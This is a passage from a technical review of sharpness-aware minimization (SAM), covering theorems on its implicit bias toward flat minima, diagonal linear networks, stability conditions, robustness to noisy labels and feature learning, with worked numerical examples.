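If a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient for each example is zero. An ascent step proportional to the gradient then has zero length, and SAM leaves the weights unchanged. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded from this that the zero-loss solutions of ordinary training are also solutions for SAM without normalisation. Any difference in test error must therefore come from each algorithm's implicit bias, meaning which of these solutions it reaches. Theorems about implicit bias describe the trained weights, so a claim about test error needs a further argument.

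### Which curvature SAM reduces

Wen and colleagues proved the most general theorems about the solutions SAM reaches. They assume that the zero-loss weights form a smooth surface, that the loss curves upwards in every direction leading off that surface, and that gradient descent with tiny steps would reach the surface from the starting point. The learning rate η and the radius ρ must be small. The theorems cover the normalised ascent step.

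Under these assumptions, training has two phases. In the first, SAM behaves like gradient descent and gets within a distance of order ηρ of the surface. In the second, which takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, it moves slowly along the surface towards lower curvature. Full-batch SAM reduces the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, while SAM with one example per step reduces the trace. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, 1/(ηρ²) is 4,000 steps, about ten epochs of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, so the second phase could plausibly fit inside a normal training run.

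The movement along the surface comes from a term that the first-order picture of SAM leaves out. With u for the unit vector along the gradient, the gradient at the perturbed point is

∇L(w + ρu) = ∇L + ρHu + (ρ²/2) ∇(uᵀHu) + …,

where the last gradient treats u as fixed. Close to the surface, the first two terms point almost entirely across the valley. The third term also has a part along the valley floor, and that part points towards higher curvature in the direction u. Stepping against it lowers the curvature. If u is the top eigenvector, uᵀHu is λ₁, and each step moves the weights along the surface by about −(ηρ²/2)∇λ₁.

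The argument therefore depends on the gradient lining up with the top eigenvector. Wen and colleagues proved that it does for full-batch SAM, to within an angle of order ρ, if the top eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second. For a single example, the alignment is automatic at a zero-loss solution of a network with one output, because the loss on that example curves in only one direction and its gradient has to lie along that direction. The top eigenvalue of that example's Hessian is then also its trace, and averaging the traces over all examples gives the trace of the full Hessian.

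A loss with four weights makes the differences visible:

L = F₁(x₁, x₂) x₃² + F₂(x₁, x₂) x₄², with F₁ > F₂ > 0.

The loss is zero wherever x₃ = x₄ = 0, and there F₁ and F₂ set the two nonzero curvatures. In Wen and colleagues' simulations, full-batch SAM ended where F₁ was smallest, and SAM with one term per step ended where F₁ + F₂ was smallest. They also ran plain gradient descent on the loss at the ascent point, which SAM is meant to approximate by leaving the Hessian term out of the gradient. Gradient descent ended where F₂, the smaller curvature, was lowest, so leaving out that term changes which curvature falls.

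Neither theorem covers a batch of 128. When the examples in different batches have different steepest directions, no single set of weights lines up every batch's gradient with that batch's top eigenvector. Wen and colleagues give a counterexample with two quadratic losses. The full-batch theorem also needs ρ/η to be small, but it is 0.5 at the settings above, and the analysis leaves out momentum, weight decay and normalisation layers. On test error, they leave open whether the training loss, the size of the weights and the trace together limit the population loss of the trained network.

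### Bouncing across a valley and drifting along it

The gradient lines up with the steepest direction because of the bouncing in the worked valley step. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022) analysed this bouncing for a quadratic loss in any number of dimensions in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They proved that from almost every random start, full-batch SAM ends up in the same bounce along the steepest direction, at a distance a = ηλ₁ρ / (2 − ηλ₁) on either side of the minimum. Their theorem requires ηλ₁ < ½ and a unique top eigenvalue. The worked step had ηλ₁ = 1, outside that range, but the formula still gives the right bounce there. For this loss, the solution to the min-max problem that motivated SAM is the minimum itself, not the two points SAM bounces between.

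The proof flips the sign of the weights at every second step. A bounce between +a and −a then becomes a fixed point, and SAM becomes ordinary gradient descent on a different function. That function has stationary points that correspond to bouncing along each eigenvector, but only those for the steepest direction are minima. The others are saddle points, so a small disturbance moves the weights away from them.

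On a real loss the curvature changes from place to place, and bouncing turns this into a drift. Take two weights and the loss

L(x, y) = ½ k(y) x², with k(y) = 1 + y².

Every point with x = 0 has zero loss, and the curvature there depends on y and is lowest at y = 0. The slope in the y direction is ½k′(y)x², so it is zero wherever x = 0. Gradient descent from (0.1, 1) with η = 0.1 quickly reaches the line x = 0 and changes y by less than 0.003 in total.

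SAM with ρ = 0.05 keeps bouncing, and its ascent step takes it further up the wall, to a distance a + ρ = 2ρ/(2 − ηk) from the floor. The slope in the y direction isn't zero there, so every step changes y by

−(η/2) (2ρ/(2 − ηk))² k′(y).

At y = 1, y changes by −0.0003 per step. This change has the same sign on both walls, so it accumulates, while the movements in x cancel out. After about 2,400 steps, y has fallen to 0.5 and the curvature from 2 to 1.25.

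Bartlett and colleagues proved this formula for a general smooth loss, with ∇λ₁ in place of k′ and a small error term. Two gradient computations per step are therefore enough to follow the slope of the curvature, which is a third derivative of the loss. Their result covers a single step that starts exactly at one of the bounce points, whereas Wen and colleagues analyse the whole run.

SAM can drift toward flatter points even without a set of equally good solutions to move along. In one simulation by Bartlett and colleagues, the loss had a single minimum and was flatter only where it was higher. Gradient descent went to the minimum, while SAM drifted to the flatter points. Whether the extra flatness is worth the higher loss depends on how flatness relates to performance on new data. Bartlett and colleagues call that relationship their most important open problem.

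### Diagonal linear networks

Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied a model simple enough to show which solution training reaches and when that solution predicts well. The model predicts a number from d features using a coefficient vector β, so its output is the sum of βⱼxⱼ. But training adjusts two weight vectors, w₊ and w₋, from which the coefficients follow:

β = w₊² − w₋², squaring each entry separately.

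A diagonal linear network can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent moves through them differently. In ordinary linear regression with more features than examples, gradient methods started from zero reach the solution with the smallest Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. In the diagonal network, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight, so large weights grow faster than small ones.

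Let every weight start at the value α > 0, which makes β zero at first. Woodworth and colleagues (2020) had already worked out where gradient descent with infinitesimal steps then goes. If it reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution that minimises

φ(β) = Σⱼ α² q(βⱼ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The function φ is called the potential. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so when α is large, φ ≈ Σβⱼ²/(4α²) and training finds the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log|z|. When α is tiny, φ is therefore close to log(1/α²) times Σ|βⱼ|, and training finds the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Solutions with a small ℓ1 norm tend to be sparse, meaning most of their coefficients are zero.

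Two training examples with three features are enough to show the effect. The examples are (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), both with target 1. A predictor that uses only the third feature fits them, and so do many that combine all three. The table shows the solution that gradient descent reaches for four values of α. The last two columns give the average squared error on new data with independent features of mean zero and variance one, first for true coefficients (0, 0, 1) and then for (0.35, 0.35, 0.5).

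| Initial value α | β₁ and β₂ (equal) | β₃ | Error, sparse truth | Error, dense truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.501 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.204 | 0.712 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.911 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

All four solutions have zero training loss. A smaller α reduces the test error if the true coefficient vector is sparse and raises it if that vector is spread over all the features.

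### Why SAM acts like a smaller initialisation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that SAM in this model reaches the minimiser of the same potential, but with a smaller α. The reason involves the product w₊w₋, which ordinary training leaves unchanged. For a given feature, let g be the feature's value times the prediction error, averaged over the training examples. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, w₊ changes at the rate −g·w₊ and w₋ at the rate +g·w₋. One shrinks at the same proportional rate as the other grows, so w₊w₋ stays at α² throughout training, and the final solution therefore still depends on the starting point.

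The ascent step multiplies w₊ by 1 + ρg and w₋ by 1 − ρg. To first order in ρ, the rates of change become

w₊: −(g + ρg²)·w₊ and w₋: +(g − ρg²)·w₋.

The terms in g still cancel in the product, but both terms in ρg² shrink it. At the end of training, the feature behaves as if its weights had started at

α · exp(−ρ ∫ g² dt),

where the integral runs over the whole of training.

In n-SAM, g² is the square of the average of the single-example terms. In 1-SAM, where each example has its own perturbation, the average of their squares replaces g² and is never smaller. If two examples contribute +1 and −0.8, the square of the average is 0.01, but the average of the squares is 0.82. Errors on different examples largely cancel before the ascent step in n-SAM but can't in 1-SAM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate that the effect is about n times stronger in 1-SAM for Gaussian inputs and many more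 features than examples, though they describe this comparison as informal.

Their experiments agree with the theory. On a sparse regression problem, full-batch n-SAM and ordinary training reached about the same test loss, and 1-SAM reached a clearly lower one. Tuning ρ separately for each method did not close the gap. The training loss went to zero for all three methods, most slowly for 1-SAM. In the theory, slower convergence means a stronger bias, which would explain 1-SAM's lower test loss, because the exponent is roughly proportional to the integral of the training loss over the run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use the same integral to interpret runs that switch SAM on late in training.

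The theorem describes the solution but not its test error. The evidence for lower test error comes from the experiments and from the general fact that a small ℓ1 norm helps when the ground truth is sparse. The theorem also assumes that training reaches zero loss, that the steps are infinitesimal and that the ascent step isn't normalised. Its exponent is accurate only to first order in ρ.

Without normalisation, all of the bias has to build up before the loss reaches zero, whereas normalised SAM keeps drifting along the valley floor. In this model the two effects point the same way. At a zero-loss solution, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to

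Σⱼ mⱼ √(βⱼ² + 4(w₊w₋)ⱼ²),

where mⱼ is the average square of feature j. As the products w₊w₋ shrink, this approaches Σⱼ mⱼ|βⱼ|. If all the features have the same scale, the solution with the smallest trace is therefore the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and both results predict sparse coefficients for single-example SAM.

If the features differ in scale, large ones contribute more to the trace than small ones. They also tend to have larger exponents in SAM's effective initialisation, so the potential penalises them more. SAM can therefore favour a small feature over a large one even when the large one would give a smaller ℓ1 norm.

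Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar preference for simple solutions in a nonlinear network. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units on 12 points in one dimension, from five random starts. The curves fitted with SAM were simpler than those from ordinary training, seemed to use only a few of the units and varied much less between starts. With so few points, they saw no substantial difference between 1-SAM and n-SAM.

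### Depth and the order in which features grow

*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) extends the diagonal model from regression to classification and to any number of layers. The model's coefficient vector β is the entry-by-entry product of one weight vector per layer. The paper uses the logistic loss on data that a linear rule can separate perfectly. This loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the relevant outcome is the direction in which β ends up pointing.

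They proved that SAM on a one-layer network ends in the same direction as gradient descent, the one that separates the classes by the widest Euclidean margin. With two layers, SAM can behave very differently, even on a single training example. If that example has features (1, 2) and a positive label, gradient descent on the two-layer network always ends up relying on the second feature, the larger one.

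The difference is easiest to see in a variant of SAM that perturbs every weight by the same amount ρ. If a weight in one layer is positive but smaller than ρ, the ascent step makes it negative. The gradient for the matching weight in the other layer then has the wrong sign, so the descent step shrinks that weight instead of growing it. Moon and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network whose layers start at the same values, every feature whose weights start below ρ dies out, and the network ends up using the largest of the features that start above ρ. For example, if ρ = 1 and the larger of two features starts with weights of 0.5 and the smaller with weights of 1.5, the trained network uses only the smaller feature.

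With three layers, the smaller feature can win even if both starting weights are above ρ. The winner is the feature with the largest value of size × (starting weight − ρ). If ρ is 1 and the features have sizes 1 and 2 and starting weights 2 and 1.4, these values are 1 and 0.8, so the smaller feature wins. Without SAM they would be 2 and 2.8, and the larger feature would win.

With standard SAM and two layers, the effect is temporary. Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss goes to zero, β ends in the same direction as under gradient descent. On the way, though, the network first relies on small features and only later on large ones. If both layers start at the same values w, their equations give a feature of size μ the growth rate

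μ − cμ², where c = ρ / (√2 · ‖μ ⊙ w‖),

and ‖μ ⊙ w‖ is the length of the vector of feature sizes times weights. This rate is highest for features of size close to 1/(2c). Early in training the weights are small and c is large, so small features do best. As the weights grow, c falls and the favoured size increases. For the features (1, 2), the growth rates are 0.5 and 0 when c = 0.5, and 0.8 and 1.2 when c = 0.2.

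Moon and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the normalisation of the ascent step, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion's analysis leaves out. The behaviour also shows that a theorem about the limit of infinite training can miss what happens in a run of ordinary length, because such a theorem would not distinguish SAM from gradient descent here. The results of Moon and colleagues describe which features the network relies on, and much of the detailed theory is for one training example. Early reliance on small features would lower the test error only if those features carry information that the large ones lack.

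### Minima that cannot hold the weights

We can also learn which solutions an algorithm reaches by working out which ones it would leave. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, the displacement grows and the weights escape. A minimum is linearly stable if the weights stay close to it under this approximation. Random batches add noise, which makes some minima unstable even when λ is below 2/η.

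*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) derives such stability conditions for SAM. It replaces the length of the gradient in the ascent step with a constant s. SAM then acts like gradient descent on a loss whose curvature is λ + (ρ/s)λ² instead of λ. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05, s = 0.1 and no noise, gradient descent is stable at curvatures up to 20, but SAM only up to about 5.4.

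Treating s as constant is a strong simplification near a minimum, where the real gradient shrinks. Under this approximation, SAM either converges to the minimum or diverges from it. Bartlett and colleagues showed that on a quadratic loss the actual algorithm instead settles into a bounce of fixed size. The condition is therefore less useful for predicting where SAM ends up than for showing that sharp directions disturb it more than flat ones.

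With noise, stability also depends on how much the losses of different examples curve in the same directions, which Chang and Khanna measure as coherence. If the losses of n examples each curve equally in one direction, the coherence is 1 when every example has its own direction and n when they all share one. For a given top eigenvalue, higher coherence lets SGD stay at a minimum with a larger learning rate. A network that memorises by using a separate hidden unit for each training example has no overlap between examples.

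They apply this to a two-layer network whose label is the product of the first two inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. They construct a family of perfect solutions in which each hidden unit responds to one pattern of signs in the first C inputs. Only two inputs matter, so C = 2 is the simplest solution, while C = 5 also uses three irrelevant inputs. All of these solutions have the same trace, but their coherence is proportional to 1/2^C, so the coherence for C = 5 is one eighth of that for C = 2. Chang and Khanna conclude that SGD favours the simpler of two equally flat solutions, and that SAM strengthens this preference.

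The theorem does not fully support that conclusion. The trace is the same for every C, but in this construction the top eigenvalue, like the coherence, falls in proportion to 1/2^C, because fewer examples share each hidden unit. The paper's condition for SGD to diverge compares the learning rate with the coherence divided by the top eigenvalue, so the two factors of 1/2^C cancel.

Their measurements on trained networks are also hard to reconcile with the claim that SAM favours high coherence. Coherence was 133.9 with SGD and 65.7 with SAM at ρ = 0.1, while the trace was 52.0 with SGD and 29.1 with SAM. The number of components needed to explain 90% of the variation in the learned features was slightly lower with SAM, at 5.6 compared with 6.2, which fits the idea that SAM finds simpler solutions. None of their theorems bounds the test error.

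One theorem in the paper shows that perturbing the weights at random, instead of uphill, leaves the condition for escaping a minimum the same as for SGD, although the weights leave unstable minima somewhat faster. This suggests that SAM's stricter condition comes from the direction of its perturbation.

In August 2026, Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, turned the stability argument into a formula containing the settings that a practitioner chooses. For SAM with batches of b examples, every linearly stable zero-loss minimum satisfies

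λ₁ ≤ ∛( bΓ / (2ρη²) ),

where Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the gradient during training. If Γ stays the same, doubling ρ or halving the batch size lowers the limit by 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%. The proof assumes a squared loss, a network that is linear in its weights near the minimum, and a full-batch gradient that is negligible next to the gradients of single examples.

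Γ isn't a hyperparameter, though, and SAM may change it. In the bouncing valley, the gradient at the turning points has length ηλ²ρ/(2 − ηλ), which is proportional to ρ. If this kind of bouncing determined Γ, ρ would cancel out of the bound. The formula predicts an effect of ρ only if something else, such as small-batch noise, keeps Γ roughly constant.

Experiments support the predicted direction. Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. In all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, the top eigenvalue tended to fall as ρ increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 49. In a separate comparison on a ResNet-18, the top eigenvalue was 290.5 with SGD and 166.6 with SAM.

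Deng and Pang also calculated the rank correlation between the part of the bound that depends on the settings, ∛(b/(2ρη²)), and the best test accuracy of each network. If a tighter limit on curvature led to better generalisation, the correlation should be negative. It was +0.905 for the ResNet-18 and +0.907 for the VGG-19, so settings that allowed more curvature tended to give more accurate networks. They do not remark on the conflict. The comparison shows that a setting can force the weights into flatter minima without improving test accuracy. It doesn't show that flatness is harmful, because it pools all the settings, including learning rates and radii that may have been too large to train well.

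## The explanation from features and noisy examples

Only some of the information in a training set carries over to new data. A photograph labelled "boat" shows a particular sky and some camera noise as well as the boat, and occasionally the label is wrong. A network that fits every training example may have used any mixture of these. SAM could therefore lower test error by changing the mixture, regardless of its effect on curvature. Researchers who take this view mostly study the gradients of individual examples rather than the Hessian.

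### A signal patch and a noise patch

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, proved that SAM beats SGD on a simple artificial data set. Each image has a label of +1 or −1 and consists of P patches of d numbers. One patch, in a random position, contains a fixed vector μ (the signal) multiplied by the true label. The other patches within an image all contain the same random noise vector ξ, which has standard deviation σ in every entry, differs between images and is unrelated to the label. A small fraction p of the labels is wrong in both the training set and new data, so the lowest possible error rate on new data is p.

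The network has one convolutional layer with m filters for each class, and its output weights are fixed. For a patch x, a filter w outputs w·x if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network can fit the training set by learning μ or by memorising each image's ξ, but only learning μ helps on new images.

Let R = ‖μ‖/(Pσ) be the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, training reaches a loss below any chosen ε, and that the error rate on new data then depends on R:

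- with SGD, it is at most p + ε if R⁴ ≥ C₁d/n
- with SGD, it is at least p + 0.1 if R⁴ ≤ C₂d/n
- with SAM followed by SGD, it is at most p + ε for any R above a logarithmic factor.

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the theorem doesn't cover SGD between the two thresholds. It therefore proves a gap between SAM and SGD only for signal strengths from about 1 to about (d/n)^¼. The theorem also requires d to be at least of order n² and of order nR², so the top of this range is about n^¼ or more, which is about 10 or more with 10,000 examples. The theorem concerns the error rate, not the expected cross-entropy loss.

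A rough calculation gives SGD's threshold. All n examples push the filters along the same vector μ, so their effects add up. Each example also pushes the filters along its own noise vector, which is almost perpendicular to the others when d is large. By the time SGD has memorised the noise, the signal contributes about nR²/d to the output. On a new image, the memorised noise vectors overlap with the new noise only by chance, and together they contribute about √(n/d). The signal's contribution is larger when R⁴ > d/n.

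SAM's ascent step prevents much of this memorising. Suppose a filter w for the correct class has w·ξ = 0.3, where ξ is an image's noise vector and has length 10. Lowering w·ξ raises the loss, so the ascent step moves the filter against ξ. A move of 0.05 lowers w·ξ by 0.5, to −0.2. The filter's response to the noise is then zero at the perturbed point, and so is the gradient of that response, so the descent step doesn't add this noise vector to the filter. If the signal μ has length 2, a move of 0.05 changes w·μ by at most 0.1. The noise vectors get longer as d grows and μ does not, so the ascent step mostly affects the filter's response to noise.

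Chen, Zhang and colleagues proved that, with a suitable radius, SAM's perturbation switches off every correct-class filter that responds to the noise of an image in the current batch. Under SAM the memorised noise stays below a constant while the signal's contribution grows to order 1. The Hessian can't describe this mechanism, because it only covers changes too small to switch any filter off.

The simulations agree with the theorem. With 20 training examples, no wrong labels and d between 1,000 and about 20,000, SAM reached low test error over a wider range of signal strengths than gradient descent did. Learning rates of 0.1 and 1 widened gradient descent's range, but the range remained narrower than SAM's.

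### Why wrong labels do less harm

SAM's largest reported gains are on data with wrong labels, and the curvature of the loss at the final weights can't explain them because they appear earlier in training. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels changed. Test accuracy peaked long before the loss converged, and SAM's best test accuracy was 17 points above SGD's.

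The explanation starts from the order in which a network learns its training examples. Correctly labelled examples are the majority, so at first they determine the direction of the gradient, and the network fits them first. As their losses fall, their gradients shrink, and the wrongly labelled examples begin to determine its direction instead. A method that delays this change can fit more of the correctly labelled examples before it starts memorising the wrong labels.

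The gradient for one example is the product of two factors. For an output f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1, the descent direction is

y · [1/(1 + eᶻ)] · ∇f(x), where z = y·f(x).

The factor in square brackets, which Baek and colleagues call the logit scale, is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. The other factor, ∇f, is the network's Jacobian, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. SAM can change either factor because it computes both at the perturbed point.

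In a linear model the Jacobian is x, so SAM can only change the logit scale, which multiplies x in the gradient. With a separate ascent step for each example (1-SAM), this scale becomes 1/(1 + e^(z − ρ‖x‖)), where z is the example's margin. If ρ‖x‖ = 1, a well-fitted example with z = 4 has its scale raised from 0.018 to 0.047, a factor of 2.6, while a badly fitted one with z = −4 has its scale raised only from 0.982 to 0.993. The well-fitted examples are mostly the correctly labelled ones, so SAM keeps their gradients larger for longer.

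Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,000 features, 500 training examples and 40% wrong labels. The best test accuracy rose steadily as they increased ρ from 0 to 0.18. As ρ becomes very large, the weights on all examples approach the same value, and the model moves towards the average of all the inputs multiplied by their labels. Wrong labels shorten that average along the true signal but don't change its direction.

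Full-batch SAM, by contrast, gave little benefit in the same model until ρ was very large (Baek and colleagues used 100,000). At large radii it ended with a smaller Hessian trace but a lower test accuracy, and they found no correlation between the trace and test accuracy in this model.

Reweighting also occurs in deep networks trained with SAM. To test whether this reweighting matters, the paper splits 1-SAM into two variants. L-SAM takes only the logit scale from the perturbed point, and J-SAM takes only the Jacobian. The table gives the best test accuracy of the ResNet-18 with 30% wrong labels.

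| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| L-SAM (perturbed logit scale only) | 54.13% |
| J-SAM (perturbed Jacobian only) | 69.17% |
| 1-SAM (both) | 69.47% |
| SGD with penalties on the last layer | 60.8% |

J-SAM keeps 98% of the gain and L-SAM keeps about 10%. A two-layer ReLU network and a two-layer network with no activation function behaved the same way. The accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, partly because Baek and colleagues used no data augmentation or learning-rate schedule. They also replaced batch normalisation, which is hard to use with 1-SAM, with layer normalisation.

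To find out what the Jacobian does, they analysed the two-layer linear network f(x) = v·(Wx). Write a = Wx for the activations between the layers. The gradient of the output is a for the weights v, and vxᵀ for W. Let J be the length of the two together. The ascent step then changes W to W − ρyvxᵀ/J, and at the perturbed point the gradient for v is

a − (ρy‖x‖²/J) v.

Multiplying by the label y gives the usual term ya and an extra term −(ρ‖x‖²/J) v, since y² = 1. The extra term shrinks v whatever the label is. A similar term in the update of W shrinks the activations a. J-SAM therefore acts roughly like SGD with a penalty on the size of the last-layer weights and the activations.

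Smaller weights and activations mean smaller outputs, which keep the loss of every example within a narrower range. Correctly labelled examples then keep some loss, and some gradient, even after the network classifies them correctly, and wrongly labelled ones dominate the gradient less. Baek and colleagues suspect that this explains SAM's benefit. They tested this directly by adding both penalties to SGD, which recovered about half of SAM's advantage (last row of the table). In the ResNet-18, the weights and activations also shrank significantly during SAM training.

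On clean labels, the same penalties improved on SGD by only about 1 point, while SAM improved on it by about 8. So even for this network, the analysis explains part of SAM's gain when some labels are wrong, but very little of its gain on clean labels.

Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, pointed out that SAM also enlarges the gradients of wrongly labelled examples, so it isn't obvious why those examples lose influence. They looked at individual entries of the gradient. When two examples of the same true class share a feature but only one is correctly labelled, their gradients for that feature have opposite signs.

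Suppose the model favours the true class by a margin of 2 on both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled example, and ρ‖x‖ = 1. SAM raises the correctly labelled example's gradient from 0.12 to 0.27 and the mislabelled one's from 0.88 to 0.95, so the net push towards the wrong label falls from 0.76 to 0.68. This is again the logit-scale effect, which Baek and colleagues found to be of little use in deep networks, so the linear derivation does not settle how SAM helps there.

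Luong and colleagues also have evidence from deep networks. On CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels, SAM reduced between 35% and 45% of the gradient entries, compared with SGD, throughout training. The SGD gradient restricted to those entries became increasingly aligned with the gradient of the wrongly labelled examples alone, with a cosine similarity peaking at about 0.7. Some of this alignment is expected, since wrong labels dominate the whole gradient late in training.

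They then ran SAM but put SGD's values back into the reduced entries. By the last epoch, the network had fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for ordinary SAM, and it did about as well as SAM on the correctly labelled examples. Reducing these entries is therefore necessary for SAM's resistance to fitting wrong labels, although the experiment doesn't show whether the logit scale or the Jacobian causes the reduction. Their SAM variant, SANER, reduces the same entries further without computing extra gradients. It memorised fewer wrong labels than SAM and had higher test accuracy.

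### SAM fits the wrong labels in the end

Networks trained with SAM still memorise wrong labels, but later than with ordinary training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after replacing 60% of the labels with random ones. SAM had a noticeably lower test error than ordinary training, and not only near a minimum. But later in training, SAM also began to fit the wrong labels, and its test error rose.

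SAM can reach nearly zero training loss, which means memorising the wrong labels when there are many. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that SAM needs early stopping in this case, either by monitoring validation error or by limiting the number of epochs. They noted that Foret and colleagues limited the number of epochs in their experiments.

SAM's lead over SGD is much smaller in comparisons that score each method at its best epoch. With 60% wrong labels, the lead was 4 points in *ASAM* (2021), which introduced the adaptive variant of SAM. Someone with a few thousand trustworthy labels for validation could get part of SAM's benefit by stopping SGD at the right time.

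Test error does not always rise when a network begins to overfit. Baek and colleagues found that neither SGD nor SAM lost test accuracy at that point on a small data set of flowers with 20% of the labels wrong.

### Learning more than the easiest feature

Correctly labelled data can also mislead a network if an easy clue is enough to fit the data. Most photographs of water birds show water, so a network can learn the background and neglect the bird. SGD tends to learn the simplest feature that fits the training data, which is called simplicity bias. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) asked whether SAM learns the neglected features better than SGD does.

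The researchers used four data sets in which two features both predict the label. CelebA contains photographs of faces, in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Waterbirds places birds on backgrounds that usually match their habitat. The other two join a handwritten digit to a small photograph or a picture of clothing. After training, the researchers froze the network and fitted a separate linear classifier (a probe) for each feature to the last-layer activations. They fitted and tested the probes on data in which the two features were unrelated, so a probe for one could not rely on the other. The hard feature is the one for which the probe on the SGD-trained network has the higher error. The table gives percentage errors.

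| Data set (hard feature) | Test error, SGD | Test error, SAM | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 5.2 | 4.6 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| Digit and photograph (photograph) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Digit and clothing (clothing) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

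SAM lowered the probe error on the hard feature in all four cases. The improvement is convincing on CelebA, but on Waterbirds and the clothing data it is about the size of the variation between the four runs. SAM also improved the easy feature on three of the data sets, and on two of those it improved the easy feature more than the hard one. The word "balanced" therefore fits CelebA better than the clothing data.

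To study the cause, Springer and colleagues built a small problem with two features, one in which a straight line separates the classes and one shaped like a spiral. The network computes a score Φ₁ from the first feature and Φ₂ from the spiral, then adds the scores with weights v₁ and v₂. They perturbed only these two weights. The ascent step raises the loss by cutting the weight of whichever score contributes most.

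For example, suppose the line and the spiral both have weight 1, and a typical example with label +1 scores 4 on the line and 1 on the spiral. With ρ = 0.5, the ascent step reduces the weights to 0.51 and 0.88, so the spiral counts 1.7 times as much as the line in the descent step.

1. The spiral's part of the network gets a larger share of the update, as if it had a higher learning rate.
2. Examples that only the line classifies correctly get more weight. An example with scores (4, −1) has a margin of 3 at the original weights and 1.18 at the perturbed ones, so its logit scale rises from 0.05 to 0.23.

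Springer and colleagues then added each effect to SGD separately. Each improved the spiral score by a similar amount, and the two together matched SAM. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that SAM spreads the weight more evenly over the examples and gives more of it to those that the hard feature fits badly. They could not check the learning-rate effect on real data, because that would require knowing how every layer represents each feature. That effect may matter more than the weighting of examples, since the Jacobian mattered much more than the weighting in the label-noise experiments.

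Another measurement seems to conflict with this. Andriushchenko, Bahri and Mobahi (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that SAM lowers the rank of a network's features, which is the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary across inputs. The rank fell at various layers of fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, on regression, classification and image-text matching tasks.

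"Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features" explains how SAM lowers feature rank in a simple two-layer network. SAM switches off a significant number of activations entirely, so the features span fewer directions. The paper confirms this theoretically and finds that it can also happen in deep networks, although the overall mechanism there is more complex, especially with self-attention.

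A layer could use fewer directions and still give better probes. It could lose the directions that it used to memorise single images and keep those that encode hair colour and gender. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring the rank and the probe errors on the same networks.

### Simplicity bias in attention models

In February 2026, Gangavarapu and colleagues argued that SAM also reduces simplicity bias in transformers. Their model is a single layer of attention without the usual softmax function. Each input sequence contains pairs (x, y) that follow a random linear rule, and the model must work out y for a new x. The features are the main directions in which x varies, and each has a strength λ. Gradient descent learns these directions one at a time, from strongest to weakest, with a sudden drop in the loss for each.

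For small ρ and early training, a single weight v describes the learning of each feature. Up to a shared time constant, its rate of change is

gradient descent: λ²v²
SAM: λ²v² − (2ρ/√3) λ²v.

SAM slows the learning of every feature, so any gain for the weak features is relative to the strong ones. Gangavarapu and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the total learning time is spread over the features. They proved that SAM makes the spread more even when ρ is smaller than about 0.87 times the initial weight.

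The theorem gets the direction of the effect right, but the effect it proves is too small to matter. Suppose two features have strengths 2 and 1, the initial weights are 0.1, ρ = 0.08, and early training ends when each weight reaches λ^(−⅓), where λ is the feature's strength. Gradient descent then needs 2.2 and 9.0 units of time to learn the strong and weak features, and SAM needs 6.6 and 26.8. The strong feature's share of the total time rises from 19.5% to 19.8%. Under these equations it can never exceed 20%, because the factor λ² alone sets that limit, and smaller initial weights bring gradient descent even closer to it. In the paper's simulations, the drops in the loss did come more evenly with SAM throughout training, and the median test loss over 25 runs was lower.

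### How closely the models match real training

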